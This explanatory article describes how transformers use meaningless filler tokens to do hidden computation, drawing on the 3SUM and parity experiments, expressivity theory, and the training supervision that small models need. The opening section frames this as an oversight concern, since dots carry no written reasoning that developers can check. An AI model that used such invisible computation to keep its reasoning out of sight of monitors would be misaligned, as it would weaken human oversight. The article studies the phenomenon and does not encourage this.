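# How transformers learn to compute over filler tokens, and what supervision they need

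## What is filler-token computation?

Filler-token computation is a language model's use of meaningless tokens between a question and its answer to do extra calculations. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The filler may be a row of dots, the numbers from 1 to 100, or placeholder Latin. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) defines filler as a fixed sequence that is the same after every question, so it carries no information about any particular one. If a model still answers more questions correctly with the filler than without it, the improvement comes from the model's internal processing, which a reader cannot see in the text.

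Researchers are interested in filler tokens partly because of oversight. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check that reasoning for signs of trouble, but a row of dots contains no reasoning to check. Filler tokens also bear on an older scientific question. Written reasoning improves language models' answers, but some of the improvement might come from the extra computation that any additional tokens allow, regardless of their content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used dots to separate the effect of extra computation from that of the written reasoning itself.

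### How a transformer processes a sequence

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens and output a probability for each token that could come next. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in terms of the residual stream, an idea taken from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has one residual stream, which starts as that token's vector, and each layer adds something to it.

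A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: at each position it gives a weight to every position up to and including the current one, and brings in a weighted mixture of what the vectors there contain. The feedforward part then works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. The effect of one layer at one position is therefore:

new vector = old vector + information from attention + output of the feedforward part

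Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at position 12 can use positions 1 to 12 but not position 13. The layers run in order, so attention in layer 5 mixes the vectors that layer 4 produced. After the last layer, the model derives the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the last position, as described in *Think before you speak* (2023). The vectors at earlier positions affect that prediction only through attention.

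During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. The loss at a position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. Because later positions draw on earlier ones, the loss on a late token also changes what the model computes at earlier positions. The vector at a position can therefore come to hold information that helps predict a much later token, even if it doesn't help predict the next one.

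### Three ways to reach one answer

The test set in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) includes the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The answer is 74 + 6 = 80. Pfau and colleagues distinguish three protocols for giving a model this kind of question, which differ only in what comes between the question and the answer.

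| Protocol | Tokens between question and answer | Where the number 74 can be before the answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | None | In the model's vectors at the question and at the point of answering |
| Chain of thought | "Tungsten is 74, carbon is 6, and together they make" | In the vectors, and in the text itself |
| Filler tokens | ". . . . . . . . . ." | In the vectors, including those at the dots |

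Under the immediate-answer protocol, the model has to recall both numbers and add them without writing anything before the answer. Under chain of thought (CoT), it generates the intermediate words one at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. In the filler condition, the experimenter usually inserts the dots (prefilled filler), although a model can also generate them itself. The prompt often contains a few solved examples in the same format (few-shot examples) so that the model follows the protocol.

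The main measure is uplift, which is accuracy with filler tokens minus accuracy with an immediate answer, in percentage points. A positive uplift shows that adding filler helped, but not why, because inserting tokens also shifts positions and changes the attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues therefore decline to attribute uplift to extra computation alone.

### What a dot adds

A dot adds a position with its own residual stream, even though the dot itself carries no information. Every layer runs at that position as it does at any other. Attention there can read from the whole question, the feedforward network can process what attention brings in, and the resulting vector can hold a result such as 74. Attention at the answer position can then read that result in a later layer.

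The dots are all the same token, but the model can compute something different at each one because their positions differ. Most models add a position signal to their vectors or build one into attention. Even without such a signal, each dot has slightly more text before it than the previous dot does. One dot can therefore hold the number for tungsten while another holds the number for carbon.

Brauer and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in DeepSeek V3, a large model with publicly available weights. They applied the model's output step early, at each layer, to the vectors at ten dots to see which number each vector came closest to encoding. The first atomic number was strongest at the first few dots, and the second appeared further along. On questions that the model answered correctly, the sum emerged in the last layers, just before the answer. Without filler, up to 15.8 percent of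 the attention from the answer position went to the question. With dots, that share fell to 3 or 4 percent at the same layer, while 13 percent went to the filler when there were ten dots and 18 percent when there were a hundred. Information was travelling from the question to the dots and from the dots to the answer. Finding a number in a vector does not prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also copied the stored contents of the dot positions from one question into another, and the answer to the second question moved toward the answer to the first.

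The order of the question and the filler also matters. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a dot placed before the question can't hold any information about it. Filler placed there gave no uplift on these tasks.

A model can need the additional positions because the answer position can do only a limited amount of computation. Its vector has a fixed size, and each layer does a fixed amount of work there. A task that requires many small, separate calculations, such as comparing every pair of numbers in a list, can exceed what one position can do in a few layers. With enough dots, each comparison can have its own position, and all of them can happen in the same layer. Pfau and colleagues built their main experiment on such a task, a search for three matching items in a list.

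The extra positions also add little time. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) call filler "padding" and treat it as a restricted chain of thought in which every token is blank. Since all the tokens are known beforehand, the model can process them in parallel, whereas it has to generate a real chain of thought one token at a time.

### What a dot cannot add

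Filler makes the computation wider but not deeper. Suppose a four-layer model completes an intermediate result at a dot in layer 3. A later position can use that result in layer 4, the last layer. If the result is complete only in layer 4, no other position can use it, because attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below. The next dot enters the first layer as the vector for a dot, whatever the earlier dots computed, so it doesn't continue where the last one stopped. The longest chain of dependent steps between question and answer is therefore four layers long, however many dots there are.

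A written CoT token removes this limit. The model converts its final-layer vector into a token, say "74", and that token enters the first layer at the next position, so the result can pass through all four layers again. Ten written tokens before the answer allow a chain of up to 44 layers (four for each written token and four for the answer), while ten dots allow four. *CoTFormer* (2023) compares the process to running the same model repeatedly on its own output, except that each new token can also attend directly to the earlier ones.

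In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalize the contrast. A model's depth limits how many serial steps it can perform without written tokens, and writing *T* tokens raises that limit to *T*. They also trained transformers on tasks that seem to require serial steps, including repeated squaring and finding the order of a set of objects after a long series of shuffles. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold, while those that answered directly needed great depth or failed altogether.

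Filler can still help on questions with several steps. The ceiling on sequential steps matters only when a question needs more of them than the model has layers, and large models have many. Qwen3-235B, which Baherwani and colleagues examined, has 94. Filler can also help indirectly, if spreading a hard step over several positions lets the model finish it in fewer layers and leaves more for the next step. Brauer and colleagues studied small systems of equations in which the model must find one unknown, use it to find a second, and then find the answer. With 25 dots, the intermediate values formed in the same order across the layers as in a single pass without filler, but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. On this task, then, the filler computation looked like the model's ordinary single pass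 with more positions to work in, and little like a hidden chain of thought.

Fixed-depth transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. Pfau and colleagues point out that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens are still limited to TC0, because the equivalent circuit becomes polynomially wider but no deeper. TC0 includes multiplying two numbers but, under a standard conjecture, not tracking a long series of shuffles.

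### What a model could compute and what training finds

Within that upper limit, filler increases what idealized transformers can compute. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that filler lets a model with bounded numerical precision compute functions that it could not compute otherwise. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding can solve every problem in TC0, under a simplified form of attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this result also holds for the softmax attention of real models and for different vector sizes, as long as numerical precision grows with input length. With constant precision, padded transformers reach only AC0, a smaller class without majority gates.

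These results all concern expressivity, meaning what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. They guarantee that suitable weights exist but don't show how to find them. Learnability concerns what training actually finds, given the data and the optimizer. The two are easy to confuse in experiments, because a model that fails after training may lack the capacity or may have missed the solution. For example, London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute parity, which means telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The models learned it with filler tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them, though no number of failed training runs can show that suitable weights don't exist.

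The computation a model learns depends heavily on the targets in its training data. Suppose a model trains on the tungsten question with ten dots and then "80". At nearly every dot, the correct next token is another dot. The model soon predicts these almost perfectly, and the loss on them gives no indication of what the vectors should hold. The only informative target is the answer, which amounts to one bit if the question is true-or-false. Training would have to use that single label, over many examples, to get some dots to hold 74, others to hold 6, and the answer position to add them.

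Dense supervision means training targets for the intermediate results as well as for the final answer. A written chain of thought provides these targets automatically, because the model has to predict the tokens "74", "6" and "80", and each has its own loss. A sequence of dots has no place for such targets, because a dot replaced by "74" is no longer filler. Pfau and colleagues supplied them indirectly, by mixing sequences with written intermediate results into the same training data as sequences with dots.

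Small models of 34 million parameters learned to use filler dots when their training also included written reasoning that was parallelizable, meaning that each step followed from the input alone. Models trained only on dots, or on dots together with reasoning whose later steps depended on earlier ones, generally did no better than models without filler. This is consistent with tests from 2023, in which commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

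In tests of 13 newer large models, Baherwani and colleagues found that many gained from filler on simple synthetic tasks, by as much as 13 percentage points. Brauer and colleagues also measured gains in DeepSeek V3 and in Kimi K2, another large model with public weights. Neither group had trained the models to use filler, and there is no public record of the developers giving them the special data that the small models needed.

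## Which problems can a small transformer solve with dots but not without them?

The benchmarks on which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler may not have included tasks that need the extra parallel computation it allows, so Pfau and colleagues built two artificial tasks that do. In 3SUM, the model searches a list for three matching items, and the number of possible triples grows much faster than the list. In 2SUM-Transform, the model reads an encoded list with the key at the end, so it can't do the work while reading. On both tasks, small transformers trained from scratch did far better with filler than without it.

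### The 3SUM task

An input to 3SUM is a list of tuples, each made of a few digits. The question is whether any three tuples in the list add up to zero in every digit. Addition is modulo 10, which means that only the last digit of each sum counts, so 7 + 5 gives 2. In symbols, the model must decide whether this statement is true for three different positions *i*, *j* and *k*:

∃*x*ᵢ ∃*x*ⱼ ∃*x*ₖ : *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ + *x*ₖ = 0 (mod 10)

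The sign ∃ means "there exists". Pfau and colleagues illustrate the task with the list 01, 10, 73, 27. One way to solve it is to add up every pair, then look for a third tuple that brings the sum to 00.

| Pair | Sum | Tuple needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 + 10 | 11 | 99 | No |
| 01 + 73 | 74 | 36 | No |
| 01 + 27 | 28 | 82 | No |
| 10 + 73 | 83 | 27 | Yes |
| 10 + 27 | 37 | 73 | Yes |
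| 73 + 27 | 90 | 10 | Yes |

The last sum is 90 because 7 + 2 is 9 and 3 + 7 is 10, with the 1 dropped. Adding 10 gives 00, so the answer is True. The same triple appears in the table three times, once for each of its pairs.

The parallelizable chain of thought in the training data is essentially the second column of this table, written out before the answer. In the training format, a letter labels each tuple by its place in the list, as in "A05 B75 C22 D13", and the letters of each pair come before its sum. If a third tuple brings the pair's sum to 00, its letter can replace the sum. The chain for this list ends with "CD B" because 22 + 13 = 35, and adding tuple B, 75, gives 00. To save computing time, Pfau and colleagues randomly dropped one character from each pair of letters and each two-digit sum, which left two characters for every pair of tuples.

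### How dots can carry out the search

A transformer can do the same search without writing anything down, if it has enough dots:

1. In one layer, each dot attends to two of the tuples and adds them. The dot's place in the row determines which two, so the division of labour is the same for every list.
2. In the next layer, each dot attends to the whole list again and looks for a third tuple that completes its sum to zero.
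3. In a later layer, the answer position attends to all the dots and outputs True if any of them has found a match.

This takes three layers, however long the list is. The second step works because attention is good at matching pairs. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) proved that a single attention unit can find two numbers in a list that add up to zero modulo a given number. They also introduced Match3, the three-number version on which Pfau and colleagues based 3SUM. Once a dot holds the sum of two tuples, attention only has to match that sum with a third tuple.

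A list of 14 tuples contains 91 pairs and 364 triples. At this length, the models in the experiments had 184 dots, about two per pair, which matches the two characters per pair in the written chain. One dot per pair would be enough for the algorithm, so about half the dots are spare. Working with pairs instead of triples saves more as the list grows, since 28 tuples contain 378 pairs but 3,276 triples.

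### Why three nested quantifiers

Pfau and colleagues chose 3SUM because of its quantifier depth, which is the number of quantifiers ("there exists" or "for all") nested inside one another. "Some tuple in the list is 00" has depth one, "some two tuples add up to zero" has depth two, and 3SUM has depth three.

An attention layer relates positions two at a time. Each position can stand for one choice of tuple, and attention from that position runs over the choices for a second. This covers two nested quantifiers but leaves no obvious place for a third, so Pfau and colleagues thought a transformer probably can't express 3SUM in a single pass without filler when the list is long. They argued that, with suitable position signals, *n*^*k* filler tokens are enough for a problem of quantifier depth *k* on a list of length *n*, because each token can stand for one way of choosing the *k* items.

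Merrill and Sabharwal later turned this argument into a proof for an idealized transformer. They assign one padding token to every combination of values that the variables can take, and one layer to each level of nesting in the statement. When the model has to resolve "there exists an *x*ₖ", each token already holds the truth value of the statement's inner part for its own combination. It then attends to the *n* tokens that share its values for all the other variables, and averages their truth values. If even one is true, the average is at least 1/*n*, so a threshold of 1/(2*n*) separates "at least one" from "none". For "for all", the threshold is just below 1.

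For 3SUM at length 14, this general recipe would take 14³ = 2,744 tokens. The algorithm with one dot per pair needs only 91, because attention covers the third tuple and the order within a pair doesn't matter. Both constructions show that filler is sufficient for the task, but not that a transformer without filler must fail, so Pfau and colleagues tested that part of the claim experimentally.

### Results for longer lists

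The models were small versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, with 34 million parameters, 4 layers, 6 attention heads and vectors of 384 numbers. Each tuple entered the model as one vector that encoded its digits and its place in the list. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual, since a language model would normally read each digit as a token. They estimated that demonstrating the same gap between filler and no filler with digits as tokens would have taken two to four times as much computing power.

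All models trained on 10 million examples. In the filler condition, the models made 5 passes (epochs) through data in which half of the examples contained the written pair sums and half contained dots, and the test used only sequences with dots. In the experiment on list length, the models without filler trained for 25 epochs on only lists followed directly by answers. Their training was unstable under the original settings, so the researchers strengthened the regularization and set a tighter limit on the size of the weight updates. For every run, they report the best accuracy at any epoch on 2,000 held-out examples.

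Models learned the task with and without dots when the lists had six three-digit tuples. As the lists became longer, the models without dots became less accurate. At length 12 they were 66 percent accurate, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random, while the models with dots stayed at 100 percent. The gap is far too large to come from the choice of test examples.

However, the gap is between separately trained models, not two prompts given to the same model. The filler models also saw written pair sums during training, while the models without filler in this experiment did not. The gap could therefore come partly from what those sums taught the filler models about the problem, as well as from what the dots contributed during the test.

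### Results for longer tuples

The gap at length 12 required sequences of more than 150 tokens. If a model with 4 layers needs inputs that long before filler helps, a model with a hundred layers might need impractically long ones. Pfau and colleagues therefore also made the task harder without adding dots. They kept the list at 8 tuples and added digits to each, so every comparison involved more information.

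At length 8, filler helped once the tuples had six digits. At length 10, three digits were enough. So filler can help on fairly short inputs if each item is complex enough. But six-digit tuples are already a complicated problem for a 34-million-parameter model. Pfau and colleagues concluded that integer addition would probably not be rich enough for large models to benefit from filler, but suggested that natural-language tasks might be.

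The paper describes the no-filler baseline in this experiment in two different ways. In the outline of the experiments, the baseline model trains on an even mixture of written reasoning and immediate answers, and is tested with no tokens between question and answer. The caption for the length-10 results matches this description. In the discussion of the length-8 results, the model trains on a mixture of written reasoning and filler sequences, and is tested on the filler sequences. Under the second description, the baseline model is given dots but has learned from reasoning whose steps depend on one another, and that training generally didn't teach models to use the dots. This would still be a fair comparison for the effect of the training data, but it wouldn't measure how well a model can answer immediately.

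The researchers used a mixture because they wanted the strongest baseline they could find. At length 8, models trained only on immediate answers did worse than models that also saw written reasoning.

### Do the dots hold the computation?

To test where in the model the work takes place, which accuracy alone doesn't show, Pfau and colleagues took a model that had learned to solve lists of 14 three-digit tuples with 184 dots. They froze every layer except the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to produce the answer with fewer dots, separately for each number of dots. Because the frozen layers determined the vectors at the dots, the accuracy indicated how much useful information the remaining dots held.

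Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98 percent at about 110 dots, or 60 percent of the full row. This fits the pair algorithm well. A list of 14 tuples has 91 pairs, so an efficient model would finish its additions about halfway along the row, and the remaining dots would improve accuracy little.

The retrained layer might have done some of the calculation itself and benefited from extra positions regardless of what they contained. As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to a model trained with filler on lists of 10 single digits, a version easy enough that another model solved it perfectly with no intermediate tokens. The retrained layer reached 100 percent accuracy with 2 percent of the dots, the smallest share they tried, so extra dots don't automatically raise accuracy.

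The control task is much easier than the main one, so it can't rule out that the retrained layer contributes more on the harder lists. The test also doesn't identify what individual dots contain. It shows that information relevant to the answer accumulates along the row at about the rate the pair algorithm would produce, but a different division of the computation among the dots could give a similar curve.

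The post *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a related check on 3SUM. Whenever filler was the model's most probable next token, the second most probable token was inserted instead, and the answers did not change. This is weak evidence about the dots themselves, because Pfau and colleagues' models reached 100 percent on written reasoning as well as on dots, and a model with both skills could give the same answers from either kind of token.

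### A question that arrives at the end

The second task isolates another reason extra positions might help. In plain 2SUM, the model counts the pairs in a list that add up to zero modulo 10, which a standard transformer can do in a single pass. In 2SUM-Transform, Pfau and colleagues disguised each list with one of ten transformations and put that transformation's label at the end. Each transformation shifts every digit in the list, using a separate random amount for each digit. In one example, the model reads 17, 84, 09 and 39, followed by the label P5. Under P5, the first three stand for 08, 73 and 35.

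The position that holds 17 comes before the label, so it can't use the label to recover 08. It also can't match 08 with a partner unless it checks all ten transformations, which takes ten times as many comparisons in a brute-force search. Positions after the label can attend to both a disguised tuple and the label, and work out the true value. Pfau and colleagues compare this to a prompt in which a long document comes before the question about it.

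The filler for this task repeated the disguised list with dots in between, for example "97 . 80 . 94 .", to imitate a language model that restates a question before answering it. Strictly, filler is a fixed sequence, but the repeated tuples here differ from one question to the next. The repetition adds no information, but it puts each tuple right beside the dot where the model could decode it. The written chain of thought has the true tuple in place of each dot. The number of filler tokens grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas the number needed for 3SUM grows with the square of the length.

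| Condition | Highest accuracy in five runs |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| No intermediate tokens | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler closed 14.9 of the 16.4 percentage points between immediate answers and written reasoning. The model without filler scored 78.7 percent, but models reached 75 percent within the first epoch, and Pfau and colleagues concluded that it had learned little beyond the statistics of the answers. Adding written reasoning to that model's training data made it perform worse, unlike in the 3SUM experiment with longer tuples.

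Results varied considerably between runs, so the researchers report the best of five. The best run is the right figure for judging whether training can find a solution at all, but it doesn't measure how often training finds one.

The parity experiment by London and Kanade helps to separate two benefits of a later position, which are access to the whole input and extra room for computation. Without filler, their models' accuracy had fallen to chance at 100 bits. When the researchers removed the restriction on attention, so that every position could attend to the entire string, the models stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits without filler. Models with filler and ordinary attention did better still. All of these models were trained with extra labels for intermediate results, and the labels differed between conditions, so the comparison is not exact. It suggests that much of the gain on such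 tasks comes from positions that can attend to the whole input, with a further gain from the extra room. 2SUM-Transform depends mainly on access to the whole input, while 3SUM depends mainly on the extra room.

### Does failure without dots show a limit of expressivity?

Pfau and colleagues interpret the 3SUM results as evidence that models without filler lack the expressive capacity for the harder lists, rather than that training failed to find the right weights. They reason that the data format was not the obstacle, because models without filler learned the short lists. They also note that the models that failed trained for five times as many epochs as those that succeeded, and that the disadvantage of models without filler grew with list length and tuple size, as expected if a single pass has limited capacity.

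Mathematical results only partly support the interpretation. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can't solve Match3 unless its number of heads or the size of its vectors grows substantially with the length of the list. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a similar limit holds even if the layer computes with infinite precision. But the models in the experiment had four layers, and for several layers Sanford and colleagues offer only a conjecture, backed by an informal argument. London and Kanade couldn't prove a general advantage for filler when numerical precision is allowed to grow with the length of the input, because mathematicians know too little about what the corresponding circuits can't do.

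The conjecture, even if true, concerns very long lists. To show that it can't be made much stronger, Sanford and colleagues constructed a transformer that solves Match3 without filler. In each layer, every position collects a batch of pairs and checks whether its own number completes any of them. The batch holds just under half as many pairs as there are numbers in a vector. With vectors of 384 numbers, that makes 191 pairs per layer, more than the 66 pairs in a list of 12 tuples. The construction assumes that the feedforward part of each layer can compute any function, which no real network of this size can do. It therefore doesn't prove that a 34-million-parameter model could solve length 12 without dots, but the known theory gives no reason to rule this out.

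Pfau and colleagues read the theory as suggesting that a transformer with 10 million parameters might handle lists of up to 10,000 items, but they call this estimate unrealistic given the constraints of learning. They suggest that a better estimate would draw on research into which functions transformers can learn. Such an estimate might well explain the failure at length 12 as a limit on learnability, but it would not show whether weights that solve the task at that length exist.

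Other researchers have found that standard transformers also struggle to learn Match3. Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained models on lists of 30 to 35 numbers, and standard attention did significantly worse than variants that compare three tokens at once. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports that standard attention still lagged behind such variants when the researchers added layers and training data. These results make it less likely that the failure comes from something specific to Pfau and colleagues' setup. But they are also training results, and building in three-way comparisons may just make the solution easier to find.

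Two details of the original experiments suggest that training explains at least part of the lower accuracy of models without filler. Pfau and colleagues note that 25 epochs were enough in most cases, but that the models without filler would probably have improved at length 8 with more computing power. The experiment with longer tuples also showed that, at the same length, adding written reasoning to the training data raised the baseline's accuracy without changing the model's size. The models trained only on immediate answers therefore scored lower than such a model could.

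When Pfau and colleagues trained models at length 14 on dots alone, without any written reasoning, accuracy stalled at about 71 percent. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, because a model of the same size had learned to solve those lists with the same number of dots. A model can evidently get stuck even when a solution is within its reach, so the 66 percent accuracy without dots at length 12 doesn't by itself establish that no solution existed. The widening gap on longer lists could come from a limit on expressivity or from a solution that becomes harder to find as the lists grow.

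## What training data taught the small models to use the dots?

Pfau and colleagues compared three mixtures of training data on 3SUM, and the small models learned to use the dots with only one of them. The table shows what each mixture puts between the list A15 B75 C22 D13 and its answer, True.

| Training sequences | Text between list and answer | Accuracy on sequences with dots |
|---|---|---|
| Half parallelizable chains, half dots | AB 80 AC 37 AD 28 BC 97 BD 88 CD B, or a row of dots | 100% up to length 12 |
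| Dots only | . . . . . . . . . . . . | About 71% at length 14, in all three runs |
| Half instance-adaptive chains, half dots | A B C 15 75 22 2 B C D 75 22 13 0, or a row of dots | No better than without filler in 8 of 9 runs |

The row has twelve dots because each dot replaces one of the characters that remain in the parallelizable chain after the random dropping.

### How written sums can train the dots

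In the successful mixture, no training sequence contained both pair sums and dots, so the models had to transfer what they learned from the sums to the dots.

Pfau and colleagues write in their abstract that learning to use filler requires dense supervision, and later in the paper that dense supervision of filler is impossible. Both statements can be true because the dense supervision comes from the half of the data that has written chains instead of dots. The list itself doesn't count toward the loss, so the only target in a dot sequence that depends on the list is the final True or False. A written chain for 14 tuples has that target too, but each of the 91 pairs adds another character that depends on the list, usually a digit of the pair's sum. The model can't predict which digit the random dropping has left in place, so the best it can do is compute all the digits and divide its probability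 equally among them.

These extra targets can affect the dots because both kinds of sequence train the same weights. Suppose the model learns to add tuples A and B so that it can write 80 at the start of a chain. The sum depends only on the list, and the position indicates which pair to add, so the same layers can do this addition at the corresponding dot. The model then predicts another dot instead of a digit, but the sum can stay in the dot's vector, where the answer position can read it. Training on the True or False at the end of the dot sequence favors weights that keep the sums there.

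Some evidence of this carry-over comes from *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024), the paper version of the LessWrong post about second-ranked tokens. Bharadwaj trained a model of the same size on a mixture of chains and dots, then applied its output step at each of the four layers. In layers 1 and 2, the most probable tokens at the filler positions were mainly digits from the list and from intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear in layer 3 and dominated in layer 4, where the digits often ranked second. This pattern is consistent with a model that does the chain's arithmetic and then replaces the result with a dot. However, half of the training sequences had chain characters in those positions, so these characters might rank second even if the answer doesn't depend on them.

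### Training on dots alone

The three models trained on dots alone started from different random weights, and the paper equates their 71 percent accuracy with that of immediate answers. That figure may overstate what the models learned. The paper describes 66 percent as near random, which makes sense only if one of the two answers was more common than the other. A model that learned little beyond the frequency of the answers could therefore score well above 50 percent.

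The result shows how hard it is to find the solution from the final label, but three runs at one length are weak evidence for a general rule. The paper doesn't report any dots-only runs that lasted longer than the standard 5 epochs or used short lists. With six tuples, True or False labels were enough to teach models to answer immediately, so a single label per list is sometimes a strong enough signal.

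London and Kanade found a similar obstacle in their parity experiment, which used strings of 20 to 300 bits and one filler token per bit. When only the final answer counted toward the loss, accuracy never rose above chance at any length. The researchers then added a label at each filler token. The label at token *j* was 1 if the string contained at least *j* ones, and 0 otherwise:

*t*ⱼ = 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ ≥ *j*, otherwise 0

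For the string 01101, which contains three ones, the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Alternately subtracting and adding the labels gives the parity: 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. A result of 1 means the number of ones is odd, and 0 means it is even. Each label depends only on the string, so the models can compute all of them in parallel. The models learned parity with these labels.

This is a more direct form of dense supervision than the one in the 3SUM experiments, because the filler tokens themselves had informative targets. London and Kanade could do this because they separated the model's input at each position from its prediction target. The input was still a blank token, but the target was a threshold value. Pfau and colleagues kept ordinary next-token prediction, which doesn't allow this separation.

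The parity result supports the view that the final answer alone can be too little to learn from. But the models without filler also stayed at chance when trained only on the final answer, so at least part of the difficulty came from parity itself, which shallow transformers struggle to learn from final answers.

### Chains whose later steps depend on earlier ones

Pfau and colleagues used instance-adaptive chains to imitate ordinary written reasoning, in which people usually break a problem down in whatever way suits it and choose each step based on what they have just found. A language model trained on such text would have to discover a parallel method by itself before it could use filler. If adaptive chains had taught the small models to use the dots, ordinary text might have been enough to teach a large model.

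An adaptive chain goes through the triples in order and checks one digit at a time. It lists a triple only if the first digits add up to zero modulo 10, and it checks each later digit only if the previous one also added up to zero. The list A15 B75 C22 D13 contains four triples:

| Triple | Sum of first digits | Sum of second digits | Written in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 7 + 2 = 0 | 5 + 5 + 2 = 2 | A B C 15 75 22 2 |
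| A, B, D | 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 | Not checked | Nothing |
| A, C, D | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | Not checked | Nothing |
| B, C, D | 7 + 2 + 1 = 0 | 5 + 2 + 3 = 0 | B C D 75 22 13 0 |

For each triple that passes the first check, the chain lists the three letters, copies the three tuples and then gives the result for the next digit. The 0 after B, C and D means this triple solves the problem, so the answer is True.

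Each position in a chain of pair sums always belongs to the same pair, but a position in an adaptive chain can belong to different triples in different lists. Here, the position after "A B C 15 75 22 2" belongs to the triple B, C, D because the two triples in between failed their first check. When the model writes out the chain, it can use the earlier tokens to identify which triple it has reached. With dots, it has to work out from the list alone which triples would have passed.

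Pfau and colleagues trained nine models on data that was half adaptive chains of thought and half sequences with dots, using lists of 10, 12 and 14 three-digit tuples. On sequences with dots, eight of the nine scored no higher than models without filler. These models trained for 10 epochs, twice as long as those that learned from pair sums, so the failures weren't due to shorter training.

### The run that reached 95 percent

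The ninth model, trained on lists of 10 tuples, scored above 95 percent on sequences with dots. It still reached 93.0 percent when Pfau and colleagues gave it only a tenth of the dots, so its score with all the dots is weak evidence that it had learned to use filler from adaptive chains.

A list of 10 tuples contains 45 pairs. At about two dots per pair, the full row has about 90 dots, so a tenth of it can handle about 9 pairs if each dot handles one. A model that relied on the pair method should lose much more accuracy than this one did. The model trained on pair sums did lose much more at length 14. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the ninth model made minimal use of its filler.

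This model had apparently found a way to solve most of these length-10 lists with hardly any extra positions. Training rarely found such a solution, so when other models of this size fail without dots at that length, it doesn't necessarily mean they lack the capacity for the task. The run provides no evidence about longer lists.

### Was parallel structure the deciding difference?

Pfau and colleagues conclude that serial, instance-adaptive demonstrations do not transfer to dots on 3SUM. The nine runs support this conclusion for the chains tested. They are weaker evidence that the pair-sum chains worked because they were parallel, since the two kinds of chain also differed in other ways.

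For one thing, the two kinds of chain demonstrate different methods. The parallelizable chain adds pairs and relies on attention to find the third tuple, while the adaptive chain examines whole triples. A list of 14 tuples contains 364 triples, about twice the 184 dots that the model trained on pair sums had at this length, so even a model that ran the adaptive method in parallel would not have a dot for each triple.

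The lack of a fixed place for each calculation may also matter, separately from the dependence between steps. To test this, a chain could give the pair sums in a new random order for each list. Each sum would still follow from the list alone, but a dot's position would no longer indicate which pair to add. If models failed to learn from such chains, independent steps would not be enough without a fixed order. The paper reports no such experiment.

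Adaptive chains are also longer, and their length varies from list to list. If the digits are random, about one triple in ten passes the first check, and each takes at least seven characters, so a chain for 14 tuples has roughly 250 characters, compared with 182 for the pair sums. To save computing power, Pfau and colleagues removed the longest 5 percent of sequences from the training data. Long adaptive chains come from lists in which many triples pass the first check, so this removed some of the lists with the most near-misses. Such a small change is unlikely to explain eight failures, but it means the models didn't learn from exactly the same range of lists.

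The parity experiment doesn't settle the question either. London and Kanade write that filler improves performance only when training provides parallelizable explicit supervision. But they used serial labels, which give the parity of the string up to each bit, only for models without filler. To test whether parallel labels are necessary, they would also have had to put serial labels on the filler tokens.

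### What other experiments could add

Bharadwaj's experiment is the closest to a replication of Pfau and colleagues' 2024 work, with the same model size, 10 million training examples and 5 epochs. Bharadwaj describes its chains as instance-adaptive, but the model's success on dot sequences doesn't necessarily contradict the eight failed runs. The lists had only seven tuples, one more than the length at which models learned 3SUM without any dots. Bharadwaj also didn't train a model on dots alone or on immediate answers, so the experiment can't show whether the dots were needed or which training data taught the model to use them.

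The original experiments also leave much of the training recipe untested. In every mixture with written chains, the chains made up half the data, so it isn't known how few would be enough. Both comparisons of training data used 3SUM, so the paper's evidence for dense supervision comes from one task. The most useful missing comparison is a 3SUM model trained on pair sums and immediate answers, then tested without dots. It would show how much a model learns about the problem from the sums, even when it has no extra tokens to compute over.

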